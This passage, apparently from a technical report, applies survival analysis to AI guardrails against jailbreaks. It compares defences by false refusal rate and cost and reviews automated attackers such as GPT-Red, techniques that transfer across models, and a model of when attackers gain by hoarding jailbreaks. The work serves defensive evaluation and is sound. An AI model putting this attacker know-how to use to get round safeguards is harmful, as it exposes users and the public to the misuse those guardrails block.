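Which of two guardrails is better may depend on how many false refusals the developer accepts. In this invented example, testers set each guardrail to three refusal rates and measured its restricted mean lifetime with a limit of 200 hours.

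| False refusal rate | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| 1% | 60 hours | 60 hours |
| 5% | 150 hours | 80 hours |

B is better for a general chatbot that can't tolerate many false refusals, while A is better for a service that can. If A's developer had tested at a 5% refusal rate and B's at 0.1%, A would have looked almost four times as strong. Plotting lifetime against refusal rate, with one curve per guardrail, shows how the comparison depends on that rate. Every point on a curve needs its own set of breaks, so it may be cheaper to draw the curves with automated attackers and use human attackers only at the refusal rate the developer plans to use.

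The extra time per answer and extra memory that a guardrail needs also matter, and Wang and colleagues measure both. Luo and Han recommend three combinations of defences, depending on what the developer values most. They tested each one on GPT-5.4 mini with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble harmful ones. Their figures for added delay come from a separate test on Llama 3 8B.

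| Priority | Cut in attack success | False refusals | Size of added models | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 100.0% | 7.6% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 seconds |
| Quality of ordinary answers | 92.3% | 8.0% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 seconds |
| Low memory use | 90.4% | 1.2% | 7.1 billion | None |

The low-memory combination blocked almost as many attacks as the middle one with far fewer false refusals, but it reduced the quality of ordinary answers by 6.3%, compared with 1.9% for the middle one. The security combination may be less robust than its 100% score suggests. Luo and Han chose attacks that succeeded against unguarded models, and they acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence.

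A developer can discard any guardrail that another one matches or beats on every measure. By this rule, Anthropic's two-stage version replaces the exchange classifier, because it uses much less compute and did slightly better on refusals and vulnerabilities per query. The production version uses even less compute but refuses more ordinary traffic than the two-stage version, so a developer choosing between them has to judge whether the savings justify the extra refusals.

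### What existing guidance recommends

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process for evaluating guardrails. Developers first state what their guardrails must prevent and which attackers they have in mind. They then describe the guardrails, gather evidence that these are sufficient, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI wants outside organisations to gather or review some of the evidence. The process is designed to show whether one product is safe enough, which doesn't require a controlled comparison with another.

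GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* says there is no agreed way to compare guardrails. It recommends shared benchmarks that include false refusal rates, standard reports of how easily attackers can bypass guardrails, and separate results for each way a company offers a model. A working group described by the security non-profit NTI (2026) treats each result as specific to the system tested and the procedure used. The system includes the model, its instructions, tools and guardrails, and the procedure includes the tasks, the testers' access and resources, and the scoring. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows a standard that calls for testing a version as close as possible to the released product and requesting another version without guardrails.

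*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) comes closest to survival analysis. It estimates the total time an attacker needs to get answers to a given number of harmful requests, with a separate curve for each type of attacker. For one request, this is the time to the first break. Separate curves would have prevented the reversal between guardrails A and B if the attacker types reflected skill.

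### What to report, and what can be recovered later

A report comparing two defences should include enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. Only some missing details can be reconstructed later.

| What to report | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Model, guardrail version and settings | Recoverable only if the developer kept records |
| Requests and definition of a break | Judges can score saved conversations again by one definition |
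| The judge's errors for each guardrail | People can check a sample of saved conversations |
| Time or queries for each attacker, including those who failed | Logs may show it; totals alone force readers to assume a constant hazard |
| Attackers' skill, access and rewards | Readers can test how much a difference could matter |
| How attackers were assigned, and in what order | Order may be in the logs, but nobody can randomise afterwards |
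| False refusal rate and computing cost | Measurable if the old version still runs |
| Planned end of the study | Lost unless someone wrote it down beforehand |

Judge errors are among the easier problems to repair. If a judge accepts a share c of real successes and a share f of failures, then

true success rate = (measured rate − f) / (c − f).

In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the formula gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second. It corrects success rates, but not the time of the first break. To correct that time, someone has to find the first real success in the saved conversations, which is only possible if the attack continued long enough to reach one.

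Missing information about testers' skill can't be replaced, but readers can work out how large a difference in skill would overturn the result. Suppose we know only that A had 91 breaks and B had 38, each in 1,000 hours, and that experts break guardrails at ten times the rate of novices. If experts supplied 10% of the hours against B, the two guardrails would be equally strong if experts supplied about 39% of the hours against A. Above that share, A is stronger. Someone who knows that A's testers were mostly experts can therefore reject the raw ranking even without exact records.

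Chouldechova and colleagues found that such repairs are often impossible without very detailed logs, and they had to run new experiments for their own case study. Anthropic's bounty results may be easier to repair, because the company has the query logs. It could publish each participant's queries and time to a first vulnerability, along with which people took part in more than one bounty. Four of the eight questions stayed the same throughout, so it could also score all four designs on those questions alone. The bounties would still differ in their rewards and underlying models, and only a new test could remove those differences.

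## Whether past survival predicts future survival

Suppose that a company's last ten guardrails lasted 60 days on average before someone broke them. The company would like to conclude that its next guardrail will also last about 60 days. That conclusion needs three premises:

- Future attackers will have about the same skill, tools and numbers as past ones.
- Guardrails break independently, so that ten lifetimes are ten separate pieces of evidence.
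- The next guardrail will be about as strong as the earlier ones, and breaking it will be worth about as much to attackers.

A forecast based on past survival may be too high or too low if attackers, guardrails or incentives change. If one discovery can break several guardrails, the average lifetime may still be right, but it is much less certain than an average of ten independent lifetimes would be.

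### Attackers keep improving

Attackers can now use AI to search for jailbreaks. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used over 700,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, which a government or a rich criminal group could afford. OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and it is continuing the search now that the model is public.

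*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained against varied defending models. The attacker earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned them for resisting while still finishing their tasks. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, so the results may not apply to requests for prohibited help. In scenarios from a public contest in late 2025, the attacker succeeded in more cases than the human contestants had. It also found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Those models had not changed, so a better attacker alone can shorten a guardrail's lifetime.

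Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites a study of 214,271 attack attempts by 1,674 people, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. Skill may explain part of that gap if better attackers were more likely to automate. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents improved on more than 30 published attack methods, mostly by recombining them, and that some of the new methods worked on models the agents had not practised on. These methods need access to a model's weights, so attackers can't use them directly on closed models.

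Even steady progress in attacks soon makes past lifetimes a poor guide to future ones. Suppose a guardrail has a constant hazard of 0.01 per day, which gives a mean lifetime of 100 days. If better attacks double the hazard every six months, an identical guardrail released a year later starts with a hazard of 0.04 per day. It would last 25 days on average if attacks stopped improving on the day of its release, and less if they kept improving.

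Defenders can use the same tools, often before anyone else. OpenAI used the attacker GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of it to train each main model since GPT-5.2. If attack and defence improve at the same speed, the hazard stays constant. But this training protects best against attacks that the developer's own tools can find, and the UK AI Security Institute's testers kept finding other attacks that worked on GPT-5.6.

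Developers can measure how much attackers have improved by keeping old guardrails and attacking them again. If a guardrail lasted 10 hours against the attackers of 2024 and lasts 2 hours against those of 2026, attackers have become about five times as fast. Developers can then divide other lifetimes measured in 2024 by five to estimate roughly what they would be in 2026. This works only if the new testers don't already know how the old guardrail failed. OpenAI says its outside testers build up knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, so the company would need to recruit some new ones.

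### One technique can break many models

One of the techniques that 0DIN published worked on 18 models. Anyone who records this as 18 separate breaks is counting one discovery 18 times. Statisticians correct for such links with an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of guardrails and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. For 20 models, the results are as follows.

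| Correlation between two models | Independent models that the 20 are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |

Shared techniques also make a period without breaks weaker evidence of future survival. Suppose that 20 models all survive for three months, giving 60 model-months without a break. The T/3 rule then gives a lower bound of 20 months on the mean lifetime. But if the main danger is a new technique that breaks all 20 at once, attackers have had only three months to find one, so the lower bound on the mean time until such a discovery is one month, however many models are in the study.

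A jailbreak that works on one model may fail on another, because companies train their models differently and use different classifiers. Of the seven jailbreaks that Kuszmar described in July 2026, only two worked on Claude. For a developer forecasting how long a single guardrail will last, correlated failures across models mainly make the estimate less precise. They are a bigger problem for anyone who plans to switch to a second model when the first one breaks, since the same technique may already work on both.

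### Whether attackers are saving their best jailbreaks

A new guardrail usually differs from the one before it. OpenAI says its cybersecurity guardrails for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. A forecast based on the earlier guardrails could therefore underestimate how long the new ones will last.

A forecast based on how long guardrails have survived could be too optimistic if jailbreaks become more valuable to attackers. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that attackers may be saving their strongest techniques for more capable models. Using a jailbreak now risks exposing it, and attackers could do more with it on a later model.

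The essay's model supposes that a saved jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a wait of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). AI capabilities double every τ months, and each doubling adds one unit to the value of a working jailbreak, which is worth one unit today. The expected value of waiting is then

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ).

The best wait is the one at which the slope of U is zero:

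Δ = h / ln 2 − τ,

or no wait at all if this is negative. For τ, the essay uses 4.3 months, the recent doubling time for the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Waiting then pays if the half-life is longer than about three months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Value if it works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
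| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 4.0 | 1.9 |

With a half-life of six months, an attacker gains only about 20% by waiting, so a little impatience is enough to change the decision. Suppose an attacker also has a 50% chance every six months of losing the opportunity, for example by being arrested. If the jailbreak's own half-life is 12 months, the two risks together give a half-life of 1 / (1/12 + 1/6) = 4 months, and the best wait falls from 13 months to about six weeks.

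The argument depends on attackers planning ahead and developers strengthening their guardrails after discovering an attack. If developers didn't, attackers would lose nothing by using a jailbreak. The essay acknowledges that some new AI models are still vulnerable to very common jailbreaks, and that the value of misuse could level off or grow faster than modeled. In the essay's model, attackers must also choose one moment to use a jailbreak, but real attackers could use it quietly on a small scale now and more widely later.

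There is little direct evidence of hoarding beyond the unconfirmed technique that a jailbreaker withheld in July 2026. According to the essay, it is reasonably likely that some well-funded groups stockpile jailbreaks, by analogy with software exploits, but attackers with no jailbreaks to save would be just as quiet. Automated search may also shorten the half-life, because other people with similar tools can find the same weakness. In *Claudini*, agents running on two different AI models independently found the same algorithmic idea.

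The essay also argues that some skilled attackers may not be trying to jailbreak models, because the models can't yet do what those attackers need. They would start once a model became useful enough, so the hazard would rise with the model's abilities. This seems more likely to matter than secret stockpiling, because it requires only that people respond to a better target. A developer could see it happen, since the number of serious attacks on its models would grow.

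### Quiet periods on hacked websites

Computer security researchers have estimated hazards that change when attackers change their behaviour. *Joint Hacking and Latent Hazard Rate Estimation* (Liu, Soska and colleagues, 2016), a short version of *Attributing Hacks*, uses data on 49,347 blacklisted websites, which were interval-censored, and 336,671 websites with no known hack, which were right-censored.

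The team treated each site's hazard as a sum:

h(t) = w₀(t) + w₁(t) + w₂(t) + …

Here t is the calendar date and w₀ is a background rate for all sites. Each other term corresponds to one feature of a site's code, such as a tag showing which version of WordPress it runs, and applies only to sites with that feature. If the background rate is 0.001 per day and a hacking campaign adds 0.02 for one version, sites with that version have a hazard of 0.021 per day and the rest stay at 0.001.

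Each term can jump on any date, because hackers often start exploiting a weakness suddenly. The method penalises the total size of the jumps to avoid mistaking random variation for a hacking campaign, so it adds a jump only when the data support it well enough.

This model described the hacks much better than a Cox model whose effects stayed constant over time. But Liu and colleagues tested both models on a random fifth of the sites, from the same years as the rest, so the result shows only that the method can reconstruct past campaigns. Predicting the next campaign is harder. In early 2013, hackers attacked a few sites that used WordPress 3.5.1, probably as a trial, and then stopped for several weeks. The estimated hazard fell back to zero just before a much larger campaign began.

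The team also fitted a version of the model in which a hazard can rise but never fall. Its hazard estimates did not drop during the quiet weeks, but it fitted the data less well overall and kept a high hazard for WordPress 3.2.1 long after hackers had mostly lost interest in that release. Developers of AI guardrails must also choose between risking a missed threat and risking a false alarm, because a few weeks without news after a partial jailbreak might mean that the danger has passed or that someone is preparing to use the technique more widely.

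In the website data, the hazards of several WordPress versions also jumped within about five weeks of each other in July and August 2011. Liu and colleagues explain that different versions can share a weakness or use the same add-ons. A method like theirs could include a term for each type of classifier, so that a new technique against one type would raise the hazard of every guardrail that uses that type. However, a study of guardrails might have only a few dozen cases, compared with their hundreds of thousands of sites, and could estimate only one or two such terms.

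### How long secret software flaws last

A zero-day is a software flaw with no publicly released fix. In the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied a private group's collection of exploits for such flaws. They measured the time from the group's discovery of a flaw until an outsider made it public. This corresponds to the life of a secret jailbreak, h in the hoarding model, not the life of a guardrail.

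The Kaplan-Meier median survival time for the 127 exploits in the survival analysis was 5.07 years. A quarter became public within 1.51 years, and another quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard to estimate the mean at 6.9 years, with a 95% interval of 5.39 to 8.84. They found no trait that clearly predicted how long an exploit would stay secret, though with so few cases they could easily have missed one.

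The study also reports that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year, whereas a constant hazard with a mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies 13.5%. The 5.7% is the median of the yearly percentages, so a few bad years hardly affect it, and it includes exploits that the survival analysis left out. Converting 5.7% into a mean lifetime gives 17 years. Even with good data, forecasts can differ by a factor of more than two depending on which summary they use.

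These lifetimes are probably much too long for jailbreaks. If h is the RAND median of about five years, the recommended wait in the hoarding model is almost seven years, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the AI model many times. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their software exploits also stop working because developers rewrite the code, often without noticing the flaw. The survival analysis left out 21 exploits that ended this way, so 6.9 years overstates how long an exploit stays useful.

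Other findings about software exploits apply better to AI guardrails. Exploits found in 2010 fared worse than those from any other year, perhaps because new protections from 2011 onwards defeated many of them at once. Researchers also said that when someone publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others rush to search the same part. A famous jailbreak could similarly draw attackers to every guardrail of the same type.

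Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it can't show how often rival governments secretly find the same flaws. Public jailbreak timelines also can't show how often the same jailbreaks are found in secret. A later RAND report estimates the cost of keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years at $125 million to $375 million. It attributes this wide range to uncertainty about how long flaws last and how complex the weapons are.

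### Forecasts that allow for change

Forecasters can let the hazard depend on the calendar date as well as on a guardrail's age. Suppose a group of guardrails had 4 breaks in 400 days of exposure in one quarter and 9 breaks in 300 days in the next. Combining the quarters gives a hazard of 13/700, or 0.019 per day, and a 43% chance that a new guardrail breaks within 30 days. The latest quarter alone gives 0.03 per day and a 59% chance. The second estimate is less precise because it uses fewer breaks, but it is better if attackers have really improved.

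To account for shared techniques, forecasters can add a shared random effect, an unknown number that multiplies the hazard of every guardrail in a group during the same period. For example, each of 20 guardrails might have a 2% chance of breaking in half of all months and an 18% chance in the other half, when a new technique is circulating. The average chance is 10%, but the number that break each month varies more than it would if each guardrail had an independent 10% chance.

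| Outcome in one month | Independent breaks | Shared random effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of breaks | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no breaks | 12% | 34% |
| Chance of five or more breaks | 4% | 14% |

A developer who assumes that guardrails fail independently would be too reassured by a quiet month and would underestimate the chance of a bad one. Estimating the random effect requires data from many months, because all the guardrails studied in a single month share the same calm or active conditions, however many there are.

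Short forecasts are safer because a trend has less time to change the result. Predicting far beyond the data was risky even in repeated sampling, where neither the attack nor the model changed. The table shows the chance of a break for a guardrail whose hazard starts at 0.002 per day and either stays there or doubles every 90 days.

| Forecast window | Constant hazard | Hazard doubles every 90 days |
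|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 days | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| 180 days | 30% | 54% |

Missing the trend causes almost no error in a one-week forecast but a large error in a six-month forecast. A one-week forecast can help a developer decide how many people to keep on call, but it is of little use to a hospital or power company that needs four months to prepare for the guardrail to break.

Forecasters can test these methods by publishing predictions and comparing them with later breaks. OpenAI does something similar for ordinary use. It has a new model answer past conversations again to estimate how often the model will produce prohibited content after release. For GPT-5.5, the simulated and actual rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published before GPT-5.5's release, because it had since changed the simulation. Developers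 who forecast guardrail lifetimes could avoid this problem by defining a break in advance and running the old method alongside any new one until the results are in.

A check of the forecasts also has to account for attack techniques that work on more than one guardrail. Suppose a developer forecasts that each of 20 guardrails has a 10% chance of breaking in the next month, and five break. If the breaks were independent, five or more in a month would be rare enough to cast doubt on the forecast. With the shared random effect in the example, that would happen about one month in seven. The correlation between guardrails is then about 0.07, so the 20 outcomes provide only as much information as 8.5 independent ones, and the developer would need many months of forecasts to judge the method.
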